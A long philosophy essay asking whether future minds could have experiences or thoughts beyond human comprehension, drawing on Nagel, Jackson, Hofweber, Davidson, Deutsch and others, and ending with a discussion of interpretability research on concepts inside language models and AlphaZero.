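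We can work out how hues would be arranged for someone whose colour vision had four dimensions, but this doesn't help us picture any of the extra colours. Ordinary colour vision has three dimensions. Two are brightness and saturation, which leaves one for hue, and the hues form a circle. We can go round it from red to green through either yellow or blue. A fourth dimension would leave two for hue, so the hues would cover a surface like that of a globe. There would be endlessly many routes from red to green, most of them through hues we have no names for.

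Near the end of his 1974 paper, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that beings incapable of having them could understand. He thought comparing scarlet to the sound of a trumpet was of little use, but that structural features of perception might be easier to describe, even though something would be left out. The philosopher Andrew Lee develops the proposal in his paper "Objective Phenomenology". He argues that facts about how experiences are structured are objective, because a person can grasp them without having had the experiences. For example, someone who has the concept of being halfway between can understand that one colour lies halfway between two others without having seen any of the three.

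Lee's version seems right, and it means that humans could learn a great deal about the minds of posthumans willing to take part in experiments. But it can't show that there is any experience to describe, since a camera with four types of sensor also has a four-dimensional colour space. It also may not determine which experience occupies each position in the structure. If the hue circle were perfectly symmetrical, two people could experience opposite colours at every point and still agree about every distance between them. Human colours are not that symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so a person who saw the two reversed would be detectable. But nobody knows whether the experiences of a new kind of mind would be asymmetrical enough to rule out such swaps.

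Thinking about structure also shows that strange minds need not have richer experiences than ours. Helen Yetter-Chappell argues in *Low-Res Consciousness* that experiences could be far sparser. When she looks straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle at the edge of her view, it looks coloured, but no particular colour. A printer can reproduce a blurred picture, because each dot has a definite colour, but it can't print something that is coloured without being any specific shade. The experience of time can also be sparse. When two sounds come between about 2 and 20 milliseconds apart, people can tell that they were not simultaneous but not which came first.

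Yetter-Chappell then applies a principle she calls More of the Same. If an experience can leave out some detail, there is no principled reason why another mind's experience couldn't leave out more. A creature might hear a whole conversation without hearing the words in any order. It might picture a triangle that was not equilateral, isosceles or scalene, which Berkeley considered impossible. She admits that she can't picture one either. She compares us to an owl philosopher who cannot believe that any creature could hear a baby cry without hearing exactly where it is. On her account, artificial minds are good candidates for sparse experience because engineers can choose which details a system represents.

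Yetter-Chappell's examples can be read another way, since a listener might hear the two sounds in a definite order and lose track of it before answering. She replies that when an experience seems to lack detail, and the nervous system is known to discard that detail, the simplest explanation is that the detail isn't there. That is reasonable for the water bottle. The step from small gaps to enormous ones is less secure, because an experience of colour that keeps losing detail will at some point stop being an experience of colour. But if she is even partly right, some experiences are beyond human imagination because they contain too little, and nobody would think this made them better than ours.

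### What an experience is like

Nagel's argument about bats concerns what a map of structure leaves out. He assumes that bats have experiences, and he chose them over wasps or fish because people are more confident that mammals have experiences. Bats perceive much of the world by sonar, which works unlike any human sense, so there is no reason to suppose that perceiving by sonar feels like anything humans can experience or imagine.

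Nagel argues that humans cannot learn what it is like to be a bat by imagining it. A person can picture having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic, but they would learn only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does. They can imagine only by drawing on their own experiences, and adding to these, taking parts away or recombining them doesn't produce the bat's experience. Nagel concludes that there are facts about the bat's experience that humans cannot grasp.

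Nagel then explains why science is unlikely to fill the gap. Scientists usually understand a thing better by moving away from how it appears to humans. Lightning is a flash to us, but a Martian without eyes could understand it as an electrical discharge. An experience, however, is essentially how something appears to someone, so a description that leaves out the point of view leaves out the experience itself. Nagel concludes that we don't yet understand how the mind could be physical, not that it is non-physical.

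In a footnote, Nagel allows imagination more reach than many of his readers have. He suggests that someone who knew what echolocation is like for blind people might roughly imagine a bat's much finer sonar, and he treats the distance between one mind and another as a matter of degree. The bat is therefore an imperfect example in an argument for completely unimaginable experiences, although the argument could still work for a sense with no human counterpart.

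In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson gave an example that involves only humans. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's brains when they see it. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up this conclusion, but philosophers still discuss the example.

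The same paper describes Fred, a less famous character who is closer to the subject of future minds. Fred consistently sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles that look the same to everyone else. He explains that he sees two colours where others see one, and that they differ as much as yellow and blue. Scientists find that his eyes and brain do separate the two groups of wavelengths, but however much they learn about him, they still don't know what the extra colour is like. Jackson adds that if surgeons could make other people's visual systems like Fred's, those people would find out.

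In "What Experience Teaches" (1988), which builds on work by Laurence Nemirow, the philosopher David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities rather than learning a fact. She can now remember seeing red, imagine it and recognise it. Knowing what it is like to see red would then resemble knowing how to ride a bicycle, which nobody can learn by reading, even though the books leave out no facts about bicycles. If Lewis is right, the facts that Nagel thought were beyond human reach are not facts. A person who studied a posthuman's brain could know every fact about its strangest emotion and lack only the ability to imagine it.

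Knowing what an experience is like differs from being able to imagine or recognise it, because a person can have either without the other. This counts against the view that such knowledge is just a set of abilities, which is attractive because it would make incomprehensible experience less mysterious. People looking at a very precise shade of red know what it is like at that moment, but a minute later most of them could neither imagine that exact shade nor pick it out from similar ones. The philosopher Earl Conee described the reverse case, in which a woman named Martha is excellent at imagining shades that lie between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she could imagine it if she tried. Until she tries, she has the ability but does not know what cherry red is like.

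Conee himself thinks Mary gains acquaintance with red, a kind of knowledge that consists in having had the experience and is neither a fact nor a skill. Lewis's bicycle analogy doesn't capture this well, though his account may still explain much of what people do with their acquaintance. The choice between the two theories matters less for the question of future minds than for philosophy of mind, because both imply that a human whose brain couldn't produce or imagine an experience would not know what it was like, however much they read. Lewis allowed that brain surgery might in principle give someone the abilities without the experience, but that too would require changing the person's brain.

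### Whether anything stays hidden

Some philosophers think that a person could know everything about an experience without having had it. In Daniel Dennett's alternative ending to Mary's story, her captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured object she sees. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how her brain would respond to yellow and to blue, and she notices that she is having the response to blue. Dennett argues that people find it obvious that Mary would learn something only because they imagine her knowing a lot, when the story requires her to know everything.

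Dennett shows that Mary could work out which colour she was seeing. A defender of Jackson will reply that she still had to see blue before she knew how it looked, and I suspect most readers will agree. But if Dennett is right, Mary succeeds only because she knows everything about colour vision, and no human is likely to know everything about a mind far larger than their own. We would then be unable to know what a posthuman's experience is like only because there was too much to learn, which is a difference in degree.

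Dennett similarly claimed that anything theoretically interesting in a bat's experience would be open to observation from outside. Sonar illustrates what such observation can achieve. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so the echo from a moth three metres away returns after roughly 17 thousandths of a second. Faint echoes fade quickly, so many bats cannot detect small insects more than a few metres away. A bat typically calls about ten times a second while searching and more than 150 times a second just before a catch, so its information about the moth comes in bursts that speed up as it closes in. The philosopher Kathleen Akins went much further into the physiology in "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?" (1993). She argued that Nagel had declared the limits of science too early, because many supposedly unanswerable questions about bats depend on neuroscience that nobody has done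 yet, such as what certain patterns of activity in the bat's cortex are for.

Akins is right that nobody should announce in advance what science will leave out. But inferring experience from physiology can mislead us even about humans. Each human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, yet a person looking through one eye sees no hole in the scene. Similarly, a bat's sonar arrives in bursts but might feel continuous to the bat. People can tell us what they see, so we can compare their reports with the anatomy of the eye. Bats can't report their experience, and the dispute between Nagel and his critics is largely about how much that matters.

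Shanahan (2025) gives a more radical reply to Nagel in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he thinks there is something wrong with the idea of an experience that is wholly hidden from others. Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People would use the word in the same way even if the boxes held different things, or nothing, so the contents play no part in what the word means. People learn words such as "pain" and "see" by living together in a shared world, and Shanahan thinks these words no longer have a clear use when applied to something that nobody could ever live with or make sense of.

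Shanahan charts the space of possible minds by their likeness to humans and their capacity for consciousness. He calls the corner for beings that are highly conscious and utterly unlike us the "void of inscrutability", and says that it is empty. If an entity's behaviour were as complex as a whole human society's but completely unintelligible to us, he would put it next to a brick on the chart, because he thinks the concept of consciousness applies to neither. In his view, we shouldn't even say that such an entity might or might not be conscious in a way we can't detect. He places the chatbots of 2024 at the edge of the void, because they share our language but not our embodied life.

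Shanahan's view still allows for very strange experiences. If humans found ways of living alongside a posthuman, they could gradually learn to talk about its feelings, as people have begun to do with octopuses. He rules out only experiences that no encounter or discovery could ever reveal, and it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have that such experiences exist.

But having no evidence of an experience doesn't mean there isn't one. Nagel pointed out that Martians who couldn't imagine human experience might conclude that there is nothing it is like to be human, and that we know they would be wrong. Similarly, a woman might improve her own brain a little every year. Her friends would follow her easily at first, then with effort, and after a few decades nobody could make sense of anything she did. If Shanahan is right, it would be a mistake to wonder whether she still feels anything.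 But her friends would surely still wonder, and she might know whether she does.

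## Could there be thoughts that humans cannot think?

The woman's friends would lose track of her thoughts as well as her feelings. Thoughts ought to be easier to share than feelings, because people can explain them to each other. People can understand that the Moon has mountains without going there, but they can't learn how a mango tastes from a description. A thought that humans could never think would have to be one that no explanation could convey, and philosophers disagree about whether there could be any.

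### Too long to say, or impossible to say

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2017), Hofweber sets aside several things that people call inexpressible but that place no limit on thought. Someone who says "I can't tell you how happy I am to see you" can describe the happiness as very great, but can't make the listener feel it through words. A fact that nobody can discover need not be ineffable either. No one will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even, but anyone can think that it was odd or that it was even.

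Other facts are merely too long to state. Hofweber's example is the distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other. He supposes that there are about 10²⁴ grains, and therefore roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, so reading out one distance per second would take more than 10⁴⁰ years. A human with enough time and memory could state all of these distances, but still could not state an ineffable fact.

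Hofweber tests whether a fact is ineffable for humans by imagining an alien that grasps the fact and has mastered our language. If the alien could not communicate the fact to us however hard it tried, the fact is ineffable for us. By this test, many apparent limits on our thought are not real limits. For example, perhaps nobody can now think about a particular rock in a galaxy so distant that its light has never reached us. But an alien could tell us the rock's name, and we could use it as we use "Socrates", a name passed down from people who knew him.

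An alien might find it harder to teach us a new way of putting thoughts together. Many human sentences attribute a property to an object, as in "the street is wet". "The street is wet because it rained" instead connects two complete statements. A creature whose thoughts all had the simpler form would not learn to think "because" by learning words for more objects. Humans may likewise lack some way of connecting thoughts. Hofweber calls facts that require such a missing form structurally ineffable, and thinks they are the ones worth worrying about.

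The test would be hard to carry out, because even if the alien tried to teach us the fact for a century and failed, we wouldn't know whether humans were incapable of learning it or the alien was a poor teacher.

### Four arguments for ineffable facts

Nobody can give an example of an ineffable fact, since that would mean stating it. Hofweber therefore relies on general arguments, including one from evolution. Human minds developed to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, some of which our ancestors had to eat and others avoid. Nothing in that history required minds that could represent everything, and we know that very small things behave unlike stones and fruit. So we should expect our minds to be suited to representing only part of reality.

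The very small is an awkward example for this argument, because physicists can represent it. Quantum mechanics describes atoms and electrons mathematically, and its predictions have been extremely accurate. Yet the physicist Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the subject, said in the 1960s that nobody understood it. In the clearest case where humans have gone far beyond what their minds evolved for, they can represent the subject but not fully understand it. One case can't show that this always happens, and if there were another part of reality that humans couldn't represent at all, they wouldn't be able to cite it as an example.

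Hofweber also argues by analogy. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but it can't represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine aliens or gods whose minds exceed ours as ours exceed the bee's. They could list facts that we are unable to represent, and those would still be facts even if no such beings existed.

This assumes that the scale on which we are above the bee continues above us, but some scales end. A laptop can carry out kinds of computation that a pocket calculator can't, but given enough time and memory, it can complete any computation that a supercomputer can. If thinking resembles computing in this respect, the bee may be below a threshold that we have already crossed.

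The counting argument uses Cantor's discovery that some infinite collections are larger than others. Every sentence is a finite string of characters, so we could list all possible sentences in order of length, alphabetically within each length, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. No numbered list can include all the real numbers, which are the numbers we can write as decimals, including decimals that never end. Given any numbered list of decimals between 0 and 1, we can build a new decimal by going through the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second number, and so on, writing 6 if the digit is 5 and 5 otherwise. The new decimal differs from every number on the list in at least one digit, so it is not on the list. There are therefore more real numbers than sentences. For each real number there is the fact that it is a real number, so there are also more facts than sentences.

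The mathematics is correct, but these facts don't pass Hofweber's test, as he later points out. We lack only names for these numbers. An alien that had a name for one of them could teach it to us, and we would know what it meant to call that number real. The argument shows that humans will always lack names for some numbers, but that is no reason to expect thoughts of an unfamiliar kind.

Hofweber's remaining argument is more persuasive. The facts are distinct from what humans can represent, so if the two matched exactly, something ought to explain the match. An exact match by luck is hard to believe. The match would be unsurprising if reality depended on human minds, but electrons existed long before people did. Without an explanation, we should expect some facts to be beyond us. This argument doesn't depend on how humans rank among possible minds. However, a threshold like the laptop's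 would explain the match, so the argument is only as strong as the case against such a threshold.

If there are ineffable facts, it seems odd that nobody runs into them. Nobody opens a door and sees something inside that they can't form any thought about. Hofweber explains this by imagining that the whole numbers can think, but only about addition, subtraction and multiplication. These operations on whole numbers always give another whole number, so the numbers would naturally conclude that there was nothing else, although infinitely many fractions lie between each of them and the next. Having no concept of division, they couldn't even ask what 1 divided by 2 was. Human thought may be closed in a similar way. If we can represent the cause of every event that we can represent, and the explanation of every such fact, then ordinary inquiry will never lead us to anything ineffable. Hofweber's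 *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, on the Blog of the APA, compares us to a squirrel living on the window sill of the Athens unemployment office, surrounded by facts about the Greek economy that it cannot represent.

The hypothesis explains why we would never notice ineffable facts even if they existed. We would also never notice any if there were none, so the hypothesis removes an objection to ineffable facts without adding evidence for them.

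### Limits on the concepts a mind can form

McGinn claims that certain problems are closed to humans because of how human minds form concepts. *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as what an electron is. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it, just as electrons are real even though monkeys can't think about them.

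McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. It could see water boil and wonder why, but it could never explain the boiling because it could not form the idea of an invisible atom. McGinn thinks humans are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward reveals experiences but not what connects them to the brain, and he argues that studying the brain will not reveal the connection either.

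He adds that a theory of how brains produce experiences would have to describe what a bat's experiences are like, which he thinks we can't grasp. This is less convincing, because people can master a theory without knowing what the experiences it describes are like, as Saunderson did with colour.

McGinn's view of consciousness conflicts with Hofweber's comparison of human thought to the whole numbers. If human thought is closed under explanation, we should at least be able to state how the brain produces experience, whether or not we ever find out that the statement is true. McGinn thinks we can ask the question but could never form the concepts in the answer. He acknowledges that people have been wrong about such limits before. John Locke believed the true science of matter would always be beyond human reach, but physicists and chemists later developed one.

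The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a more general reason to think the human mind is epistemically bounded, meaning that there are significant constraints on which beliefs it can entertain. He argued that its inborn structure must restrict which concepts it can acquire. But people also acquire concepts by relying on others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other people knew which trees they were. If humans can borrow concepts from experts and instruments in this way, their inborn structure may not limit what they can refer to. It may still limit what they can understand, since Putnam learned very little about elms by borrowing the word.

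A mind can also have all the concepts in a hypothesis and still be unable to consider it. André Kukla's *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) lists syntactic, abductive and implementational limits alongside missing concepts. Roughly, a mind might be unable to combine its concepts in the required way, might never come up with the hypothesis, or might lack the memory to hold it.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel uses a comparison with other humans rather than with monkeys or bees. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) explains that Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who speak our language but can never understand some truths that the rest of us can. Nagel then supposes that there could be beings as far above us as we are above these people, and that they might understand truths we never could.

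This comparison is better than the one with the honeybee because everyone in it can talk, so nobody can dismiss it by saying that language is the threshold and humans have crossed it. It also makes clearer what such people would be missing. A nine-year-old can memorise the statement that massive objects curve spacetime, repeat it correctly and ask a physicist whether it is true. The child can talk about curved spacetime in the same sense that Putnam could talk about elms. The example gives good support to the claim that some truths are beyond our understanding, but less to the claim that we couldn't represent them at all.

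### Could there be a language that nobody could translate?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied that another language could express truths that ours could not. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he considers how we could interpret strangers whose language nobody else knows. To find out what they mean, we need to know what they believe, and vice versa. We therefore have to start by assuming that they are mostly right about their surroundings, and match their sentences to the situations in which they use them. If they make the same sound whenever it rains, that sound probably has something to do with rain. If every attempt failed, Davidson thinks we would have no grounds for supposing that they were speaking at all.

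Davidson thinks that the idea of a true but untranslatable sentence has no clear content, because we can't understand truth apart from translation. To explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" true, we say that it is true if and only if snow is white, and in doing so we translate it. We couldn't complete such an explanation for a sentence that had no translation.

This argument is strong against a wholly alien language but seems much weaker against a partly alien one. Suppose a group of posthumans speak English to us all morning and in the afternoon use a language no human can learn. We have watched them use English to make plans, settle disagreements and correct mistakes. If they visibly did the same things in the afternoon, and their plans worked, we would have excellent evidence that they were still talking. Davidson thought that partial failures of translation always leave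 it unclear whether two speakers have different concepts or only different opinions. But the posthumans could settle that by telling us, in English, that we lacked the concepts.

Nagel answers Davidson by imagining a philosopher among people with a mental age of nine, who suggests that some truths are beyond everyone like him. If Davidson's argument were good, a sceptical neighbour could use it to show that the suggestion made no sense. Yet the philosopher would be right, and we could name some of those truths. Edward objects that Nagel explains only why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our reach, and doesn't address the reasons philosophers such as Davidson give for abandoning that belief. This is a fair complaint about how Nagel argues, but the example still shows that something must be wrong with any argument that would lead these people to reject a true suggestion.

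Edward raises his own objection, which applies even if Davidson is right. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate on the board, but the child can't follow. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate, but can't see how they fit together. Similarly, superior beings might express a truth using only concepts we have, and we might still not understand it. According to *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Davidson could therefore accept that the world has features we can't conceive, even though our language can express every truth about them.

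The chess example may be only a difference of degree. If the losing side has about 30 possible replies each time, a forced mate in four involves at most 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play, because the winner needs only one good answer to each reply. A patient child could check them all and know that the mate works without understanding why. Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them a player can force mate in 549 moves. Anyone can look up the moves, but even grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of them. At best, Davidson's argument shows that humans could represent whatever another speaker can, so it doesn't rule out this kind of failure to understand.

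### Can humans explain anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Davidson. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind can. He relies partly on a result from the theory of computing. Computations of any complexity can be built from a surprisingly small set of basic operations (Fodor, *Modularity of Mind*, 1983), so a machine that can perform those operations can run any program, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks that brains are such machines. If so, an alien's thinking would be a program that a human could also run, and the alien could outdo us only in speed and memory, both of which we can increase. Deutsch considers believing in things that aliens could explain but humans could never understand little better than believing in the supernatural.

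Humans can run programs by hand. Around 1950, Alan Turing and a colleague designed a chess program that no computer was yet powerful enough to run, so Turing played its moves by working through the instructions on paper. A clerk with a rule book, a pencil and unlimited paper could in principle run the program of a posthuman mind in the same way. At one operation per second, without sleep, the clerk would need about 32 years to do what a computer performing a billion operations per second does in one second. But Deutsch's claim is about what is possible in principle, so the clerk's slowness doesn't count against it.

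But the clerk might finish the job without understanding anything. Turing knew how to play chess, but someone who had never heard of the game could have followed the same instructions and won without knowing that anyone was playing. The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980 to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his example, a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Some of his critics reply that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rules and the paper. They may be right, but this doesn't help Deutsch, because if the clerk's system understands the posthuman's theory, then the system is a very slow posthuman and the clerk is only a small part of it.

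Deutsch's better answer is that people explain things by guessing and then criticising their guesses, rather than by following instructions. The clerk could study the rule book and try to work out what each part is for, much as scholars worked out Egyptian hieroglyphs. The success of this method with quantum mechanics and the insides of stars counts against the idea that evolution equipped humans to understand only things like stones and fruit. But the theory of computing guarantees only that a human can carry out every step, not that a human can always understand what the steps are for.

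Understanding may also require more than access to information. If seeing why a theory was true meant holding ten thousand ideas in mind at once, no number of notebooks would be enough, because the clerk could read only one page at a time. The clerk would need a larger working memory, and therefore a different brain. Deutsch accepts that such improvements are possible, so he and Bostrom disagree much less than they seem to. Bostrom thinks that present humans can't comprehend posthuman thoughts but might become able to by enhancing themselves, and Deutsch's claim is compatible with both views. Even if Deutsch is right that no thought is beyond humans in principle, a great many may be beyond anyone with a present human brain.

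### What "every fact" means

Hofweber gives four arguments for ineffable facts, then rejects them all. He thinks they depend on a mistaken picture in which facts exist independently of us, like pebbles on a beach, and people pick up some of them but not others. He thinks talk about facts works differently.

Many philosophers think that in "Mary believes that snow is white," the words "that snow is white" refer to something, just as "Mary" refers to Mary. Hofweber thinks that they specify what Mary believes without referring to anything. *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics* (Hofweber 2021) supports this with the difference between fearing that your mother will find out and fearing the fact that she will find out. The first is an ordinary worry about your mother, and the second would be a phobia of facts. If "that she will find out" and "the fact that she will find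 out" simply referred to the same thing, swapping them should not change the meaning.

An obvious objection is that if Mary believes that snow is white, she believes something, so there seems to be some thing that she believes. Hofweber replies that words like "something" and "everything" have two uses. In one use, they are about objects in the world. In the other use, they are not. For example, if I need an assistant, it follows that I need something, even though there is no particular person I need. Here "I need something" amounts to a very long statement, "I need an assistant, or I need a unicorn, or …", with an entry for every phrase in our language that could follow "I need". Likewise, a claim about everything amounts to a long series of claims joined by "and".

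He applies this to the claim that humans can represent every fact. If "every fact" has the second use, the claim amounts to a series of conditionals, one for each sentence of our language: if it is a fact that snow is white, humans can represent that snow is white; if it is a fact that grass is green, humans can represent that grass is green; and so on. Every conditional is true, because we can use every sentence of our language. So humans can represent every fact. The aliens who look down on us as we look down on bees may have better technology, but they can't represent more facts than we can, because there are no more. The full argument also allows for objects that we have no names for, which is how it deals with the real numbers.

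Hofweber considers the objection that this is a trick, like that of a man who claims to own everything because by "everything" he means everything he owns. He replies that the man has restricted the word to his own possessions, whereas the argument about facts follows from how people already use the word. He admits that linguists and philosophers have not settled which use is correct, which is largely an empirical question about language.

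Even if Hofweber is right about language, Nagel's nine-year-olds are a problem for his argument. They could go through the sentences of their own language, find that they can represent every fact those sentences express, and conclude that they can represent every fact there is. We would say they had missed general relativity. Hofweber needs to explain why the argument works for us and not for them, and it is hard to see how he could do that without assuming that our language is already complete.

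Even if Hofweber is right, aliens could have useful mental states that we lack. Suppose that they use states resembling thoughts to predict storms and design medicines, but can't teach us to have these states. Hofweber would deny that the states represent facts, since he thinks that we can state all the facts. But people who wanted the medicines would still feel that they were missing something. Hofweber also distinguishes being unable to represent a fact from being unable to understand it, and his argument, if it succeeds, rules out only the first.

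### Borrowing an alien's word

In *Alien Structure* (2024), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether reality has features that only a language built quite differently from ours could properly capture. He thinks that human languages can describe such features but can't display their structure. The obvious objection is that we could borrow words. If angels use the word "flurg" for some such feature, we can decide that our new word "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. *How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson 2026) discusses Eklund's reply, which is that we would be referring to the feature without representing it in the way the angels do. Similarly, if people used the single letter "A" to mean that Socrates is wise, the letter would be just as true as the sentence "Socrates is wise", but only the sentence has one part for the man and another for his wisdom, and so shows how the fact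 is put together.

Richardson argues that they can. Let the crossbar of the "A" stand for Socrates, let the rest of the letter stand for being wise, and let the fact that they are joined stand for his being wise. The letter now displays the same structure as the sentence. Mathematicians call such a correspondence a homomorphism. It is a rule h that matches the parts of one system to the parts of another, so that combining two parts and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule to each part and then combining:

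h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b)

Here a is the crossbar, b is the rest of the letter, and a ∗ b is the whole "A". The rule matches a to "Socrates", b to "is wise", and the whole letter to "Socrates is wise". Richardson thinks human words could correspond to the angels' words in the same way. We may not know what structure "flurg" has, but we could stipulate that "F" has whatever structure matters. He concedes that this might be impossible in practice and claims only that nothing rules it out in principle.

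The stipulation seems too easy. With "Socrates is wise", we know what both parts mean and can check that they match. Declaring that "F" has the same structure as an unknown word doesn't tell us what that structure is, just as writing "the winning numbers" on a lottery ticket doesn't pick them. Hofweber saw a similar danger in unrestricted borrowing, which would let us express any thought an alien had by saying "what the alien said at noon is true". He considers that too easy a way to show that nothing is beyond us.

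Richardson agrees that the borrower is missing something, which he thinks is a kind of understanding. A person understands a remark indirectly if they know which thing each word stands for, and directly if hearing it makes them think the thought it expresses. A human could know that "flurg" stands for flurg and follow the grammar of the angels' language without ever having the thoughts that the angels have when they speak. On his account, a language is alien if understanding it directly takes mental abilities that human languages don't require.

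Such abilities need not be superhuman. Richardson imagines a language that a listener can understand directly only by forming mental images. Most people can form them, though they may never need to do so to follow ordinary speech. People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, could learn this language's dictionary and translate from it, but they would understand it only indirectly. In the same way, humans might understand a posthuman's language only indirectly if it relied on an ability that no human has.

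Richardson's view fits most of the evidence. Referring to something is easy because language is public, so a speaker's word can refer to something the speaker could never have identified alone. Thought is less public, and Richardson allows that there may be facts no human mind could represent, even if human words can refer to them. So a human may be able to talk about a future mind's thought without being able to think that thought.

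Whether future minds could have feelings beyond ours is a different question, because a feeling isn't a fact that can be stated. If English could express every fact, a posthuman could tell us all the facts about a new emotion, and we still wouldn't feel it. The existence of ineffable facts wouldn't show that there are new emotions either, since a machine that felt nothing might grasp those facts. If posthumans had an emotion they called "flurg", we could borrow the word, learn what causes flurg and perhaps predict when a posthuman friend was about to feel it. We would then understand flurg roughly as a bright ten-year-old understands romantic love, without having felt it.

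## Do machines already use concepts that humans lack?

Nobody can study a posthuman's mind yet, but researchers can record what happens inside artificial systems that already outperform people at some kinds of thinking, alter those systems and see what changes. They can therefore already test part of the claim that future minds could have thoughts present humans cannot comprehend.

### Distinctions inside a language model

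A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and uses them to work out what to write next. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to things people have words for. For example, researchers found a pattern linked to refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether other patterns correspond to distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They use M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately interpret. X is whatever remains:

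X = M \ H

The backslash means "without". If a model used only four distinctions, for refusal, Paris, plural nouns and something nobody could understand, then M would contain all four, H the first three and X the last. The scheme leaves out any human concepts that the model lacks.

Researchers could still learn a lot about the one that made no sense. Suppose they find a pattern, labelled 417, that becomes active during certain mathematical proofs, passages of music and conversations. They could record where in the model it occurs and measure its strength for any text. They could find that strengthening it changes how the model plans, and that suppressing it removes the effect. But they would not learn from this what the proofs, the music and the conversations had in common. The label "417" would be like the borrowed word "flurg", which on Richardson's account lets people refer to something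 without understanding it directly.

Pierucci and colleagues would look for a pattern in a model that researchers can find reliably across a defined range of contexts, and that affects the model's computation or behaviour when they change it. Attempts to say what the pattern means would give weak or inconsistent answers even though the pattern is stable.

Inconsistent answers are poor evidence of an alien concept, though. Perhaps nobody has tried hard enough to interpret pattern 417, or perhaps it is three ordinary concepts that happen to overlap. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single part of a language model often responds to several unrelated things. People also use distinctions that they can't explain. Most native English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but few could state the rule.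 Linguists can describe it, so it isn't beyond human understanding.

It is also unclear how alien a member of X has to be. The first hypothetical example that Pierucci and colleagues give is a pattern that makes distant words more likely to share a feature of their spelling, which they say people could describe completely. It would be a concept that humans are able to have but had never thought of. Whenever people learn a machine's concept, it moves from X to H, so X could contain many concepts today without containing any that humans could never learn.

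Pierucci and colleagues use a version of the counting argument to show that there is room for X, but the argument is no stronger for machines than it was for facts. A system with N possible states has 2ᴺ possible distinctions, since each distinction puts every state into one of two groups. Ten light switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so they have 2¹⁰²⁴ distinctions, a number with 309 digits. No human could list them all, but the switches don't have ideas beyond our comprehension, because they don't use these distinctions for anything.

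Pierucci and colleagues accept that most possible distinctions have no significance for the model, and that it is an empirical question whether models use any that humans lack. Nobody seems to have confirmed a real case since they published their paper in September 2026.

### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

The distinctions researchers find in models are nearly always familiar, which is odd if so many are possible. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They explain it by saying that researchers mostly find what they look for. For instance, to test whether a model represents truthfulness, researchers first have to collect statements and label them true or false.

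Methods that start without labels often add them later. A common tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into thousands or millions of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* defines the "features" that such tools look for as activation patterns "that can be interpreted", which rules out uninterpretable features by definition. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers named each pattern by giving a language model ten documents in which it was active and ten in which it wasn't, and telling the model to describe the difference in a concise phrase. A language model will usually supply a phrase when told to, even if no good one exists.

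The failure to find machine concepts that humans lack is weak evidence that there are none, but it isn't evidence that there are any. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a man who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Smaller creatures would slip through his net, so his catch doesn't justify that conclusion, but it also gives him no reason to believe that such creatures exist.

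Chess provides some evidence that the search method isn't the whole explanation. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations, and that a method that didn't start from human labels also found several patterns people could interpret. This is probably because some ideas, such as king safety, are useful to anyone who wants to win at chess. Minds that deal with the same world may similarly need many of the same concepts, however different they are in other ways.

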